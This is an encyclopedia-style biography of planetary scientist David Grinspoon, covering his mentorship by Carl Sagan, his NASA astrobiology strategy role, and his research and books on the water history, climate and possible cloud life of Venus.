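# David Grinspoon: planetary scientist, astrobiologist and science writer

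## How did David Grinspoon become a planetary scientist, and what posts has he held?

David Grinspoon (born 1959) is an American planetary scientist who studies how the climates of Earth-like planets, especially Venus, change. He has written popular books on Venus, extraterrestrial life and the human effect on Earth. He was NASA's Senior Scientist for Astrobiology Strategy from 2023 to 2025 and is now a senior scientist at the Planetary Science Institute, a nonprofit research organization headquartered in Tucson, Arizona.

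He works in two fields, astrobiology and comparative planetology. *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026) follows the US National Academies of Sciences in defining astrobiology as the study of how life began and evolved, where in the universe it exists, and what may become of it. Comparative planetology compares planets so that the history of one can help explain the history of another. Venus, for instance, is nearly the same size as Earth, but its surface is hot enough to melt lead, and an explanation of climate that holds for one planet should also work for the other. The two fields overlap in the study of how a planet gains or loses habitability, the capacity to support life.

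Astrobiologists have only one biosphere to study, so they cannot define life rigorously and have to search for it with provisional definitions. When Trenner, in *Life Out There*, asked how anyone starts on such large questions, Grinspoon answered that astrobiologists break them into smaller ones. The field is young. The biologist Joshua Lederberg coined the word "exobiology" in 1960, but Mandt, Wordsworth and colleagues (2026), in *NASA Decadal Astrobiology Research and Exploration Strategy (NASA-DARES)*, date modern astrobiology to the 1990s. Grinspoon already had his doctorate by then, and he came to astrobiology through the study of planets.

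### Carl Sagan

Grinspoon grew up in Wellesley, Massachusetts, the son of Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist. One of his parents' closest friends was the astronomer Carl Sagan, who later became famous through the television series *Cosmos*. Grinspoon knew him as "Uncle Carl" from about the age of six, he told Owens in *Carl Sagan, Imagination, Science, and Mentorship*, an interview for the Library of Congress. Sagan took the children to observatories and planetariums, and once let them sit in while he lectured to his astronomy students at home, provided they kept quiet. When Grinspoon was a teenager, Sagan sent him manuscripts and asked what he thought of them. In 1976 Grinspoon stayed with the Sagans in Pasadena and watched the first pictures from the second Viking lander on Mars arrive at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions.

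Along with Sagan, the Apollo landings and a great deal of science fiction influenced Grinspoon early on, and according to Funky Science's *Who is David Grinspoon?* he knew from about the age of 12 that he wanted to be a scientist. He entered Brown University in 1977 meaning to study physics. In his first semester he took a course on Mars, the Moon and the Earth from the geologist James Head. The course "tugged me back to space", he told Bunch (2023) in *What's Out There?*. Brown allowed students to design their own majors, and Grinspoon designed one in planetary science; Bunch thinks he was possibly the first American to hold such a degree. He also took a degree in the philosophy of science, and finished both in 1982.

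Grinspoon worked for Sagan during the summers, including some in Sagan's laboratory at Cornell University, where much of the research involved trying to reproduce the chemical conditions in which life might have begun. In 1979 he was an undergraduate assistant at JPL while the Voyager spacecraft were passing Jupiter. That summer Sagan asked him for a spectrum of the Sun at a particular resolution and in specific units. Grinspoon did not know the quantum physics and mathematics needed for the conversion and was unwilling to admit it, so he taught himself in the Caltech library and wrote a fuller report than Sagan had asked for.

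Sagan also wrote letters supporting Grinspoon's applications to Brown, to the University of Arizona for doctoral study and to the University of Colorado for a faculty job. In the Brown letter, he said he had known Grinspoon for ten years. Grinspoon thinks the Arizona letter reflects Sagan's belief that planetary scientists need a thorough grounding in physics and mathematics whatever their specialty, and he has wondered whether Sagan would approve of the broader, shallower training that some astrobiologists now get. The tone of the letters changed over time, and he reads the Colorado one as a colleague's assessment of a junior colleague.

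Grinspoon also had a small influence on Sagan's work. In Hawaii in 1984, after his first talk at a professional conference, Grinspoon watched the Sun set and the full Moon rise on opposite horizons and suddenly felt the Earth turning under him. He told Sagan about it a few days later. Sagan gave the experience to the heroine of his novel *Contact*, and said so when he inscribed a copy to Grinspoon.

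Most of these stories rely on Grinspoon's memories, decades later, of Sagan, whom he was fond of, though he also told Owens that Sagan could be "dumb, petty and wrong". The letters of recommendation are firmer evidence, and survive in the Sagan archive at the Library of Congress. The archive also holds Sagan's detailed comments on the style and science of three draft chapters of Grinspoon's doctoral thesis.

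### The dust problem

In part of that thesis, Grinspoon studied what would happen to the climate of an Earth-like planet under heavy bombardment. A large asteroid or comet throws dust into the atmosphere when it hits. If impacts are frequent enough, each one arrives before the dust from the last has settled, so the air never clears, though the amount of dust rises and falls. Grinspoon wanted to know how this dust would affect temperature and daylight at the surface. He began building a climate model that could handle any amount of dust in any layer of the atmosphere, but struggled with the radiation calculations.

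On a visit to Cornell he complained about this to Sagan, who took out pen and paper and worked from the mass of the dust, the size of an average particle and its cross section. Grinspoon remembers only the gist of the sum, but the standard version is short. Let M be the mass of dust above each square meter of ground, r the radius of a grain and ρ the density of its material. Each grain has a mass of (4/3)πr³ρ and blocks an area of πr². Dividing M by the mass of one grain gives the number of grains, and multiplying by the area of each gives the total area blocked per square meter, which astronomers call the optical depth:

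τ = 3M / (4ρr)

The fraction of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−τ). For example, τ is 3 if there are ten grams of dust above each square meter, made of rock grains with a radius of a thousandth of a millimeter and a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic meter. About 5 percent of the direct sunlight then reaches the ground.

The estimate counts all light that strikes a dust grain as lost. In fact, grains scatter much of the light, and some still reaches the surface after bouncing from grain to grain (multiple scattering), so the ground is brighter than the formula implies. The estimate also treats the dust as "grey", equally opaque at every wavelength. Real dust affects incoming sunlight and outgoing heat differently, and the surface temperature depends on the balance between them. A full model has to follow the radiation through each layer of air at many wavelengths. Grinspoon knew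 that his professors at Arizona would object to leaving all this out, but also that Sagan's approach would give a decent approximation with months less work.

In Helsinki, he gave his first invited talk at an international meeting, presenting results from the dust study with Sagan as co-author. Before the talk, he showed the abstract to Donald Hunten, an Arizona professor who had invented much of the modern theory of planetary atmospheres, and said he worried Hunten would think it was crazy. Hunten replied, "Considering who the two authors are, I wouldn't be surprised."

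Other professors complained that Grinspoon had picked up Sagan's habit of oversimplifying to get quick results. He partly agrees. He says that Sagan's example led him to look for problems that a simple treatment can solve, and that recognizing them requires knowing the literature well. A one-page calculation can show whether dust from an impact would seriously dim the Sun, but it is a poor guide to how many degrees the surface would cool.

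### From Arizona to Washington

Grinspoon received his doctorate from Arizona's Lunar and Planetary Laboratory, almost certainly in 1989. The laboratory has published two dates. Its *NASA, Library of Congress Select First Astrobiology Chair* (2012) gives 1988, while its *Grinspoon Appointed as Senior Scientist for Astrobiology Strategy* gives 1989. Westword's newspaper profile *Rocket Man* also gives 1989, and Grinspoon told Owens that he was still a graduate student in 1988. This came up because Sagan's letter to Colorado is dated 1988, which Grinspoon believes is a typing error, since he had not yet applied for the job.

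From 1989 to 1991 he was a postdoctoral researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center in California under James Pollack, one of Sagan's first graduate students. He began modeling the clouds of Venus with Pollack. In 1991 he became an assistant professor at the University of Colorado in Boulder. He then moved to the Boulder office of the Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit laboratory, but the date is uncertain. Westword reports that he taught at Colorado for seven years, which suggests 1998, and then spent seven years at the institute before January 2006, which suggests 1999. *Dr david grinspoon biography*, an unsigned copy of a reference entry, lists the Colorado job as ending in 1999 and the next as starting in 2000. He remained affiliated with the university as an adjunct professor.

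During the 1990s he turned toward astrobiology. What Sagan called the "giggle factor" kept many scientists from taking the search for extraterrestrial life seriously until well into that decade. Bunch links Grinspoon's change of direction to the debate over whether a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica contained fossils. Westword dates it slightly later and links it to the Galileo spacecraft's evidence of oceans under the ice of Jupiter's moons. The two explanations are compatible. Grinspoon remained a planetary scientist, and he later published a paper with Dirk Schulze-Makuch on how life might obtain energy on Titan, Saturn's largest moon.

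In January 2006 Grinspoon became curator of astrobiology at the Denver Museum of Nature & Science, a post divided equally between research and outreach. In 2012–13 he was the first holder of the one-year Baruch S. Blumberg NASA/Library of Congress Chair in Astrobiology. He later joined the Planetary Science Institute. In the institute's 2024 report, its outgoing director described it as perhaps the largest private employer in its field. The job did not require him to live in Tucson, and he lived in Washington, D.C.

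He was at the institute in October 2022 when NASA put him on an independent team to study unidentified anomalous phenomena, the current official term for UFOs. Lunar and Planetary Laboratory's *David Grinspoon Joins UAP Study Team* describes a group of 16 with nine months to study only unclassified data. Before the report came out, Grinspoon told Bunch that the task was arguably "thankless" because no finding was likely to satisfy people who believed in a government cover-up or thought the subject frivolous. The team's report, published in September 2023, found no evidence that the sightings had an extraterrestrial origin. It concluded that the existing observations were too poor to explain many of them, often because they came from instruments not calibrated for the purpose. It mainly advised NASA to help collect better data and reduce the stigma attached to reporting.

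### NASA headquarters and the astrobiology strategy

By then Grinspoon had moved to NASA. The agency announced his appointment as Senior Scientist for Astrobiology Strategy in July 2023, and he started in August. Lori Glaze, then director of NASA's Planetary Science Division, praised his plans for collaboration between disciplines and for communicating astrobiology inside and outside the agency in the announcement, which Space Daily reprinted as *PSI's David Grinspoon Appointed to New NASA Post* (2023).

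The post was new. In *NASA Astrobiology Program Update*, a set of slides for an advisory committee, Grinspoon (2023) explained that a program scientist would look "down and in", managing the existing research grants and networks, while he would look "up and out", expanding astrobiology within NASA and beyond it. The post was needed because NASA has separate divisions for the Sun, the Earth, the planets, the wider universe, and biological and physical sciences, and questions about life cut across them. Most of that structure is older than the discovery of planets around other stars. Researchers might apply tools developed for studying the Earth to data on planets and the Sun, test the results with a planetary mission, and produce findings useful to astronomers planning a space telescope. No single division had an obvious reason to fund all of that work.

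He proposed running joint programs with other US agencies, renewing international links, and planning what scientists should do after discovering life. As a comparative planetologist, he thought that finding life elsewhere would begin a new science of comparing biospheres. He also held informal meetings with scientists from each division, and by October 2024 he was turning these meetings into a standing committee, the Astrobiology Federation, due to meet every two months.

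The largest task was a new astrobiology strategy to replace the one NASA had published in 2015. Grinspoon and McCauley Rench (2024), in *NASA Astrobiology Program Update*, argued that it was needed because, since 2015, the Perseverance rover had sampled intriguing rocks on Mars and the James Webb Space Telescope had begun to observe exoplanets. The National Academies had recently issued a survey of priorities for planetary science and astrobiology for 2023 to 2032, but they argued that it concentrated on planetary exploration and expressly left out parts of astrobiology, including some of the chemistry of life's origin. The new strategy would build on the survey and fill in the rest, starting with an open call for short papers from scientists, due in February 2025.

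Grinspoon left NASA in late 2025 without finishing it. An organization chart dated September 17 (NASA, 2025) still listed him in the post. His website, Funky Science, and Georgetown University's *David Grinspoon* both describe the NASA job as a past one, but neither gives a reason for his departure. NASA's astrobiology staff reported to the National Academies in March 2026, and he was not among the speakers listed in *NASA Astrobiology Update At Space Science Week 2026* (Cowing, 2026). He returned to the Planetary Science Institute and teaches at Georgetown as an adjunct professor.

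The strategy went ahead under the name NASA-DARES. More than 70 people served on its two task forces, the first of which drew on over 130 papers from the scientific community. The draft that Mandt and colleagues presented in June 2026 has nine focus areas, including comparative planetology as a means of understanding habitability. None has the future of life in its title, although Grinspoon had organized a conference on that theme in October 2024 and listed it in his slides that month as one of astrobiology's three fundamental questions.

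NASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until July 2 and called it a "non-consensus document" that does not rank priorities, direct funding or choose missions. It gathers earlier recommendations, gaps in knowledge and new developments, and NASA's staff can choose whether to use it when they plan. The agency had meant to publish the final version in the first half of 2026, but in October NASA's strategy page still listed the project in the third of its four phases, writing and refinement.

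## What has his research shown about the history of Venus?

Venus is similar to Earth in size, but its average surface temperature is 735 K (462 °C) and its carbon dioxide atmosphere has 92 times the pressure of Earth's. It is also extremely dry. *Venus as a Laboratory for Exoplanetary Science* (2019) puts the water in its atmosphere at 0.001 percent of an Earth ocean. Grinspoon has spent much of his career studying whether Venus was once wet and, if so, for how long.

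The main clue is the ratio of deuterium to ordinary hydrogen (D/H). Deuterium atoms have about twice the mass, so they escape less easily from the top of an atmosphere. In 1978 NASA's Pioneer Venus probe dropped through the clouds, and sulfuric acid coated the inlets of its mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms and molecules by mass. Thomas Donahue and colleagues used the hydrogen in the acid to measure a D/H ratio of 1.6 percent, about a hundred times Earth's, which they reported in *Venus Was Wet* (1982). A later analysis raised the figure to 150 times Earth's, give or take 30.

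Sunlight splits water vapor high in the atmosphere, and the hydrogen escapes into space while most of the deuterium stays behind. If no deuterium escaped and no new water arrived, a 150-fold enrichment in deuterium means that Venus has lost 149 of every 150 hydrogen atoms it started with, though it may have started with few. Donahue and colleagues put the minimum loss at 0.3 percent of an Earth ocean, enough to cover Venus to a depth of about nine meters. A much larger loss also fits, because hydrogen escaping rapidly would have carried deuterium along with it. Researchers who assumed that Venus began with as much water as Earth therefore took the enrichment as evidence of a lost ocean.

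### The deuterium argument

Grinspoon, then a doctoral student, challenged this interpretation in "Was Venus wet? Deuterium reconsidered" (*Science*, 1987). He calculated that at the rate hydrogen was escaping, the water now in the atmosphere would last only about 100 million years, a small fraction of the planet's age. Either spacecraft had happened to arrive when the last traces of an ocean were disappearing, or something was replacing the water.

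Comets were one possible source of the water in Venus's atmosphere, all of which would fit in a single comet 25 kilometers across. In 1988 Grinspoon and John Lewis, a planetary chemist at Arizona, modeled comets arriving at random while hydrogen escaped. They reproduced both the amount of water and the ratio of deuterium to hydrogen (D/H), though both varied widely in the model because a few large comets delivered much of the water.

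The reasoning takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose that a fraction k of the hydrogen escapes each year. Deuterium escapes f times as readily, so it loses a fraction fk. Comets or volcanoes add S hydrogen atoms a year, in water with a D/H ratio of R. The amount of hydrogen, H, stops changing when kH = S, and the amount of deuterium, D, stops changing when fkD = RS. Dividing the second equation by the first gives:

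D/H = R / f

The result no longer depends on how much water Venus began with. If the new water has the same proportion of deuterium as Earth's, a 150-fold enrichment requires an f of 1/150, or about 0.007. If f is 0.1, the new water must already be 15 times as rich in deuterium as Earth's.

Deuterium takes roughly 1/(fk) years to settle at this value. If hydrogen lasts 100 million years and f is 0.007, settling takes 15 billion years, about three times the age of Venus. If f is 0.1, it takes a billion years. With a low f, ordinary water is therefore an adequate source, but Venus is too young for any earlier enrichment to have been erased.

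By 1993, Mark Gurwell and Yuk Yung had recalculated how often collisions with fast oxygen atoms knock deuterium into space. They found an f of 0.13, ten times earlier estimates. Grinspoon revised his argument to use the new value in *Implications of the high D/H ratio for the sources of water* (1993) and in a conference paper, *Evolutionary Implications of a Steady-State Water Abundance on Venus*. The new value made it quite likely that Venus had reached a steady state. It also meant that the incoming water had to be 10 to 15 times richer in deuterium than Earth's, but measurements at Halley's Comet suggested that water from comets was not that rich. The Rosetta spacecraft later found that the ratio of deuterium to hydrogen at comet 67P was about three times Earth's. According to *Venusian Habitable Climate Scenarios* (2020), by Michael Way and Anthony Del Genio, this probably rules out a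 large cometary contribution to the ratio on Venus.

Grinspoon suggested that volcanoes could supply deuterium-rich water if the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, had lost nearly all its hydrogen. If deuterium leaves the mantle 80 percent as readily as hydrogen does, then once the mantle has lost all but one part in 100,000 of its water, what remains is ten times richer in deuterium. Alternatively, Venus may have lost its hydrogen very early, from an atmosphere above a global ocean of magma, and the deuterium-rich remainder may have frozen into the rock. The D/H ratio would then still be evidence of an ancient loss of water, but not of an ocean of water. He also suggested that a massive release of volcanic gas within the last billion years could have left the high ratio.

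The argument depends on how fast hydrogen escapes. In 1993 Grinspoon estimated that water had a lifetime of 100 to 200 million years, whereas other groups had calculated anything from 400 million to 5 billion. If the longest estimates are right, Venus could still be losing its original supply. More recent work supports rapid escape. In 2024 Michael Chaffin and colleagues identified another chemical reaction that expels hydrogen, which nearly doubled both the estimated escape rate and the amount of new water needed to keep the atmosphere in balance.

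### Eruptions and the greenhouse

The suggestion of a great volcanic release came from radar maps that NASA's Magellan orbiter made of Venus in the early 1990s. They showed only about 900 impact craters. Their number implies that the surface is 600 to 1,100 million years old, and lava has partly flooded only 4 to 7 percent of them. If volcanoes had been covering the planet at a steady rate, many more craters should be partly buried. Many geologists inferred that eruptions had renewed most of the surface fairly quickly and then died down. Grinspoon worked on simulations of this resurfacing with Mark Bullock, his student at Colorado, and James Head, his former teacher at Brown.

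Bullock and Grinspoon then asked what so much gas would have done to the climate. Their first paper on the subject, in 1996, dealt with the stability of the climate when gases in the air can react with rocks on the ground. A fuller model followed from Bullock and Grinspoon (2001), in *The Recent Evolution of Climate on Venus*. It calculates how heat moves through 24 layers of air containing nine gases that absorb infrared radiation, and for present-day Venus it matches the measured temperatures closely up to about 70 kilometers. The model then advances through time in these steps:

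1. Volcanoes release water vapor and sulfur dioxide. Both trap heat.
2. Sunlight helps turn sulfur dioxide and water into droplets of sulfuric acid, which thicken the clouds. The brighter clouds reflect more sunlight, and at first this outweighs the extra greenhouse warming, so the surface cools.
3. Sulfur dioxide reacts with calcite in the surface to form another mineral, anhydrite. At today's temperature this takes about 20 million years, while water vapor lasts about 160 million before its hydrogen escapes.
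4. As the sulfur runs out, thin, high water clouds replace the acid clouds. More sunlight gets in, the remaining water vapor traps heat, and the surface becomes hotter than it was before the eruptions.
5. Hydrogen escape gradually removes the water. Smaller eruptions restore some sulfur dioxide, and the climate approaches its present state.

In a simulation with enough lava to cover Venus to a depth of ten kilometers, the surface cooled by 140 K in the first 100 million years, to around 650 K. It then warmed for 400 million years to about 870 K and stayed there for at least another 150 million. With a one-kilometer layer of lava, the surface cooled by only 30 K at first, and its temperature varied by 90 K over the whole run. In a separate run with a hundred times the present water and no extra sulfur dioxide, the temperature slightly exceeded 900 K.

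Bullock and Grinspoon thought the smaller eruption more consistent with how little water Venus has today, so they considered the larger one, which produced the widest temperature swing, less likely. Their reconstruction of the planet's history still kept a peak of 800 to 870 K. They also had to guess how much gas the lava held. For water they used 50 parts per million, compared with about 1 percent in lava on Earth. The 50 parts per million came from Grinspoon's 1993 assumption of a steady state, so an error in the deuterium argument would carry over into the climate model. The model also treats the atmosphere as a single column, without winds or a difference between day and night, and omits reactions between carbon dioxide and rock because chemists did not know how fast they run.

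Grinspoon's research showed that Venus's acid clouds disappear without a fresh source of sulfur dioxide, so volcanoes must have been active within the last 20 to 50 million years. In 2023, Robert Herrick and Scott Hensley reported evidence of much more recent activity, a volcanic vent that changed shape between two Magellan images taken eight months apart in 1991.

In 1999 Sean Solomon, Bullock and Grinspoon argued in *Science* that such climate changes could also deform the crust. Rock expands by about 0.1 percent when it warms by 100 K. Because the surrounding crust keeps it from expanding sideways, warming compresses it with a stress of roughly 100 megapascals, a thousand times the air pressure at Earth's surface. Cooling pulls the rock apart. A change in surface temperature takes about 10 million years to reach a depth of 20 kilometers. Cooling after the eruptions could therefore have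 cracked the plains, and the later warming could have buckled them into wrinkle ridges, the long, low folds found on plains all over Venus.

The ridges seem to have formed across the planet within 10 to 100 million years. A change of climate could explain this because it would act everywhere at once, while differences in elevation would still set the direction of the ridges in each region. However, the explanation requires a large, fairly sudden pulse of volcanic gas. Some geologists think lava renewed the surface patch by patch over a much longer time. In that case, the temperature and the stress in the crust would have changed less.

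### Life in the clouds

The clouds that cool and warm the surface in these models are also the least hostile part of Venus. In *Astrobiology and Venus Exploration*, Grinspoon and Bullock (2007) describe temperatures of 300 to 350 K there and pressures close to that at Earth's surface. Cloud particles stay aloft for months, compared with days on Earth, which would give microbes time to reproduce. Something unidentified in the clouds also absorbs ultraviolet light. Grinspoon had raised the possibility of cloud life in his 1997 book *Venus Revealed*. He and Bullock suggested that life might have begun in an early ocean and moved into the clouds as the water disappeared.

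In 2004 Dirk Schulze-Makuch, Grinspoon and three colleagues proposed that such microbes might survive by coating themselves in rings of eight sulfur atoms, which absorb ultraviolet light. The coating might also convert some of the radiation into wavelengths that the cells could use for photosynthesis. The proposal addresses only the danger from ultraviolet light, and nobody has found the microbes or the coating.

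Acidity is a harder problem. Grinspoon and Bullock calculated a pH of 0.3 to 0.5 for the upper clouds and as low as –1.3 for the lower ones (a lower pH means a stronger acid). A microbe from hot springs in Japan grows at –0.2, so acidity alone does not rule out life in the upper clouds. But strong acid also binds water, and in 2021 John Hallsworth and colleagues calculated that the droplets have less than a hundredth of the available water that the hardiest known organisms need.

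A year later, Sean Jordan, Oliver Shorttle and Paul Rimmer tested whether sulfur-based metabolisms could explain why sulfur dioxide becomes scarce within the clouds. They found that enough organisms to cause this scarcity would also have altered other gases in ways that observers have not seen. This is evidence against abundant life, though a sparse population could go undetected. Reports of phosphine, a gas that microbes produce on Earth, revived interest in 2020, but astronomers still disagree about whether it is there. Sara Seager and colleagues found in laboratory work that several of the molecules that make up DNA remain stable in concentrated sulfuric acid, which offers some support for a different biochemistry.

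Seager's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Rocket Lab plan to send a small private probe to look for organic molecules. Finding them would not prove there is life, because ordinary chemistry can make them too. The probe would shine light on individual cloud particles to estimate their size, shape and composition, according to *Unveiling Venus* (David, 2026). In September 2026 it was still waiting for Rocket Lab's Neutron rocket, David (2026) reported in *Rocket issues delay 1st-ever private mission to Venus*.

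### Did Venus ever have oceans?

Grinspoon had argued that the D/H ratio could not prove Venus once had an ocean, but he came to think an ocean was almost certain for other reasons. He and Bullock wrote in 2007 that whatever brought water to Earth should have brought a similar amount to Venus. They allowed that chance could have made the amounts unequal, for instance if Earth received most of its water in one large impact.

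Grinspoon and Bullock also doubted the usual estimate that an ocean on Venus would have lasted only a few hundred million years. That estimate came from James Kasting's calculations, which left out how clouds respond to warming. A warmer ocean evaporates faster and makes more cloud, which reflects sunlight and slows further warming. Using a simple model, they found that this effect might have preserved an ocean for 2 billion years. In a 2005 abstract, *The history of water on Venus*, they had suggested that the loss of the ocean led to the resurfacing. On Earth, sinking plates carry wet sediment into the mantle, and the water helps keep the plates moving. Once Venus dried out, its mantle would have dried too, and any plate tectonics would have stopped.

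In 2016 Way, Del Genio, Grinspoon and colleagues tested the effect of clouds with a three-dimensional climate model. They gave Venus a shallow ocean, its present topography and the dimmer Sun of the past. Venus turns so slowly that, in the simulation, thick clouds built up on the daylight side and shaded the ocean. At its present rate of rotation, the simulated planet remained habitable until at least 715 million years ago. Way and Del Genio extended the work in 2020 and suggested that enormous eruptions ended the mild climate.

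Martin Turbet and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2021 by starting earlier, with a young, hot planet whose water was all steam. Steam on the daylight side absorbed so much sunlight that few clouds formed there. Clouds gathered instead on the night side, where they trapped heat but reflected no sunlight. The steam never cooled enough to rain, so no ocean formed.

The two models can both be right about what they simulate, because a planet that already has an ocean can stay cool even if one that begins with steam stays hot. Venus's history depends on whether its steam ever condensed into an ocean. *The Inner Solar System's Habitability Through Time* (2018) includes a scenario that might avoid Turbet's result, in which enough water arrives later to form a temporary ocean. Any ocean would also have to be reconciled with the near absence of oxygen in the air today. An ocean the size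 of Earth's would have left about 240 bars of oxygen after its hydrogen escaped, and surface rocks or the mantle would have had to absorb it.

Volcanic gas provides separate evidence. In *A dry Venusian interior constrained by atmospheric chemistry*, Constantinou and colleagues (2024) calculated how fast chemical reactions destroy water, carbon dioxide and carbonyl sulfide in the atmosphere of Venus, and what mixture of volcanic gases would replace them. Water could make up at most 6 percent of that mixture, whereas most volcanic gas on Earth is mainly steam. They concluded that the interior is dry and that Venus probably never had oceans. They favor explaining the D/H ratio by a steady supply of deuterium-rich water from a mantle that dried out during the magma-ocean stage, one of the explanations Grinspoon offered in 1993.

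A dry mantle today does not settle whether Venus once had oceans, however. Grinspoon noted in 1993 that eruptions could have dried the mantle gradually if no sinking plates returned water to it, and the 2005 abstract describes how that might follow the loss of an ocean. On present evidence the case for oceans is weaker, because it requires an explanation of how the steam condensed and where the oxygen went. Its main support is a climate model that starts with an ocean already in place.

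### Spacecraft and the next test

Grinspoon was an interdisciplinary scientist on Venus Express, the European orbiter that studied the planet from 2006 to 2014. *Climate evolution of Venus* (Taylor and Grinspoon, 2009) describes how the mission's data could improve models of the planet's climate. In 2024 Arnaud Mahieux and colleagues reported from the orbiter's measurements that the ratio of deuterium to hydrogen in water vapor rises from about 160 times Earth's ratio at an altitude of 70 kilometers to about 1,500 times at 108 kilometers. This complicates the deuterium argument, because estimates of how readily deuterium escapes now have to account for the increase.

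He also worked on the team for the Radiation Assessment Detector, an instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover that measures the high-energy particles reaching the surface of Mars. These particles would endanger microbes or astronauts there.

Grinspoon joined the science team of DAVINCI, NASA's planned Venus probe and the most relevant of his missions to the water dispute. During its descent of about an hour, the probe will sample the air and photograph Alpha Regio, a highland region that may be an ancient continent. It is also planned to measure the ratio of deuterium to hydrogen (D/H) below the clouds, replacing a measurement that depends on acid stuck in an inlet in 1978. A better ratio alone cannot show whether Venus lost an ocean or has had its water steadily resupplied, since both can produce the same value. *Formation of Venus, Earth and Mars* (2021) calls for measuring D/H together with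 the heavier noble gases. These gases hardly react with anything, so the proportions of their isotopes are better evidence of how the early atmosphere formed and escaped.

The cameras will provide a separate test by taking infrared images, which can distinguish silica-rich rocks from iron-rich ones. On Earth, large masses of silica-rich granite form with the help of water, so similar rock in Alpha Regio would strengthen the case for a wet past. In June 2026 the team lowered a prototype of the camera system from a helicopter over Crater Island, Utah, and NASA reported that its maps matched those of state geologists. NASA also reported that an engineering model of the probe passed a heat test in September.

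DAVINCI is still at an early stage. In July 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, listed it in *NASA* (2026) among projects that had not yet had a preliminary design review. Kuthunur (2026), in *NASA's ambitious 'decade of Venus' exploration may bank on 1 probe*, reported in March that the team aimed to launch in December 2030 and release the probe at Venus in January 2033. Congress provided $99 million for 2026, but the White House has proposed large cuts to NASA for 2027, and The Planetary Society's *84 NASA missions at risk under new proposal* lists DAVINCI.

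## What has he done to explain planetary science to the public?

Grinspoon has published four popular books: *Venus Revealed* (1997), *Lonely Planets* (2003), *Earth in Human Hands* (2016), which is about the human effect on the planet, and *Chasing New Horizons* (2018), written with Alan Stern. He has also been a museum curator, a magazine columnist, a regular podcast guest and the leader of a band that plays in planetariums.

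### Venus Revealed

*Learning from Venus*, a 1997 review in MIT Technology Review, describes Grinspoon's *Venus Revealed* as the first book to explain the findings of the Magellan radar mission. Five of its six chapters cover how people have understood the planet, from its movements in the sky and the myths ancient peoples attached to them, through the oceans and swamps that astronomers and novelists imagined under its clouds, to the first space probes and Magellan's maps. The last chapter is about the possibility of life there.

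His main argument is for comparative planetology. In *Venus Revealed* he imagines a controlled experiment on how planets evolve, which would involve heating a planet's worth of rock, metal and ice in a flask, leaving it for five billion years, and repeating the process with one variable changed. Nobody can do this, so the neighboring planets are the closest available substitute. Grinspoon saw Venus as a second climate to learn from, and thought other writers had missed the point by using its heat as a warning about burning fossil fuels. As an example, he cited research on chlorine chemistry above the clouds of Venus, which had helped scientists investigate how similar reactions destroy ozone on Earth.

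He also argued that the United States could fly five advanced missions to Venus for the $1 billion price of a Stealth bomber. The MIT Technology Review critic found the climate argument convincing but the financial one incomplete. If the purpose is to solve environmental problems on Earth, missions to Venus should be compared with more direct methods, such as satellites that observe Earth. Grinspoon's ozone example shows that research on Venus can be useful, but not that it is good value.

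Most reviewers liked the book's informality. Grinspoon explains orbits by comparing Venus to a runner on the inside lane, and he puts background material in sections headed "Who Cares?". Kirkus Reviews (1996) found the style breezy and slightly irreverent but the facts solid. In the online review *Rock and Roll Science*, Shalizi admired the explanations of how instruments work and how scientists reached their conclusions, both of which are hard to teach. Shalizi disclosed that Grinspoon had brought the book to his attention.

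Reviewers were less enthusiastic about the chapter on life, which the MIT Technology Review critic considered a distraction. In that chapter, Grinspoon suggests that people may be biased toward expecting carbon-based life because they are made of carbon themselves. Shalizi compared this to worrying that a wooden ruler cannot measure steel. The book was a finalist for the Los Angeles Times Book Prize.

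*The Planet Venus*, which Grinspoon wrote with the Moscow scientist Mikhail Marov, is a much more technical book. It combines Soviet and American results on the planet's geology, atmosphere, origin and evolution. The British astronomer Patrick Moore recommended it to serious students in his review, *Vermin of the sky and other worlds* (Times Higher Education, 1999), and called it a standard work, though one that would eventually need drastic revision.

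### Lonely Planets

Grinspoon's second popular book is about extraterrestrial life, a subject on which he admits there are no data. It has three parts. "History" follows the idea of inhabited worlds from ancient Greece to the space age. "Science" covers the origin of the universe, the planets and life on Earth. In "Belief" he discusses SETI (the search for radio signals from other civilizations) and visits people in Colorado's San Luis Valley who report seeing UFOs. He called the book a work of "natural philosophy", the old name for science, because he thought the subject needed speculation across disciplines as well as experiment.

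Its most original scientific proposal is the "Living Worlds" hypothesis, an extension of the Gaia hypothesis. In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that life and its surroundings together regulate the Earth, keeping the temperature, the oxygen in the air and the chemistry of the oceans within limits that suit life. Grinspoon suggested that the same may be true wherever life lasts. In this view life is a property of a whole planet, and no planet can have only a little life for long.

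In *When life went global* (2014), Grinspoon separates the origin of life from the origin of a biosphere. He compares life to a campfire, which is easy to light but needs tending until it is hot enough to draw in its own air. The first organisms on a planet would be similarly vulnerable. Once life became part of the global cycles of water and of elements such as carbon, it would help maintain the conditions it needed and would be very hard to kill off. Grinspoon guesses that life on Earth had reached this stage by 2.3 billion years ago, when microbes were adding oxygen to the oceans and air. The oldest signs of life are more than a billion years older. Venus and Mars may have had life that died out before it reached this stage.

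Three predictions follow. After billions of years, a planet should have life almost everywhere or nowhere. If a planet has life on its surface, its atmosphere should be conspicuously different from what chemistry alone would produce. A planet with life should also be geologically active, because life needs something to keep energy and nutrients circulating.

The last prediction changes the list of places to search. Scientists who look for liquid water tend to favor Mars and Jupiter's moon Europa. Grinspoon also favors Europa, whose icy surface is young and active, but he adds the clouds of Venus, Jupiter's volcanic moon Io, and Saturn's moon Titan, where methane rain fills rivers and lakes. He is less hopeful about Saturn's moon Enceladus. He told Trenner that it seems to have liquid water, but perhaps not the global cycles that a biosphere requires. He ranks Mars low for living organisms,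 though he thinks it is a promising place to look for fossils.

Mars also provides a test of his hypothesis. In a 2016 Nautilus article taken from *Earth in Human Hands*, Grinspoon discussed reports that the Curiosity rover had found traces of methane. He wrote that if the methane came from pockets of life on an otherwise dead planet, his hypothesis would be wrong. Fossils would not refute it, since he allows that life may have started on Mars and failed. A completely lifeless Mars would do little to confirm it, because life may never have begun there.

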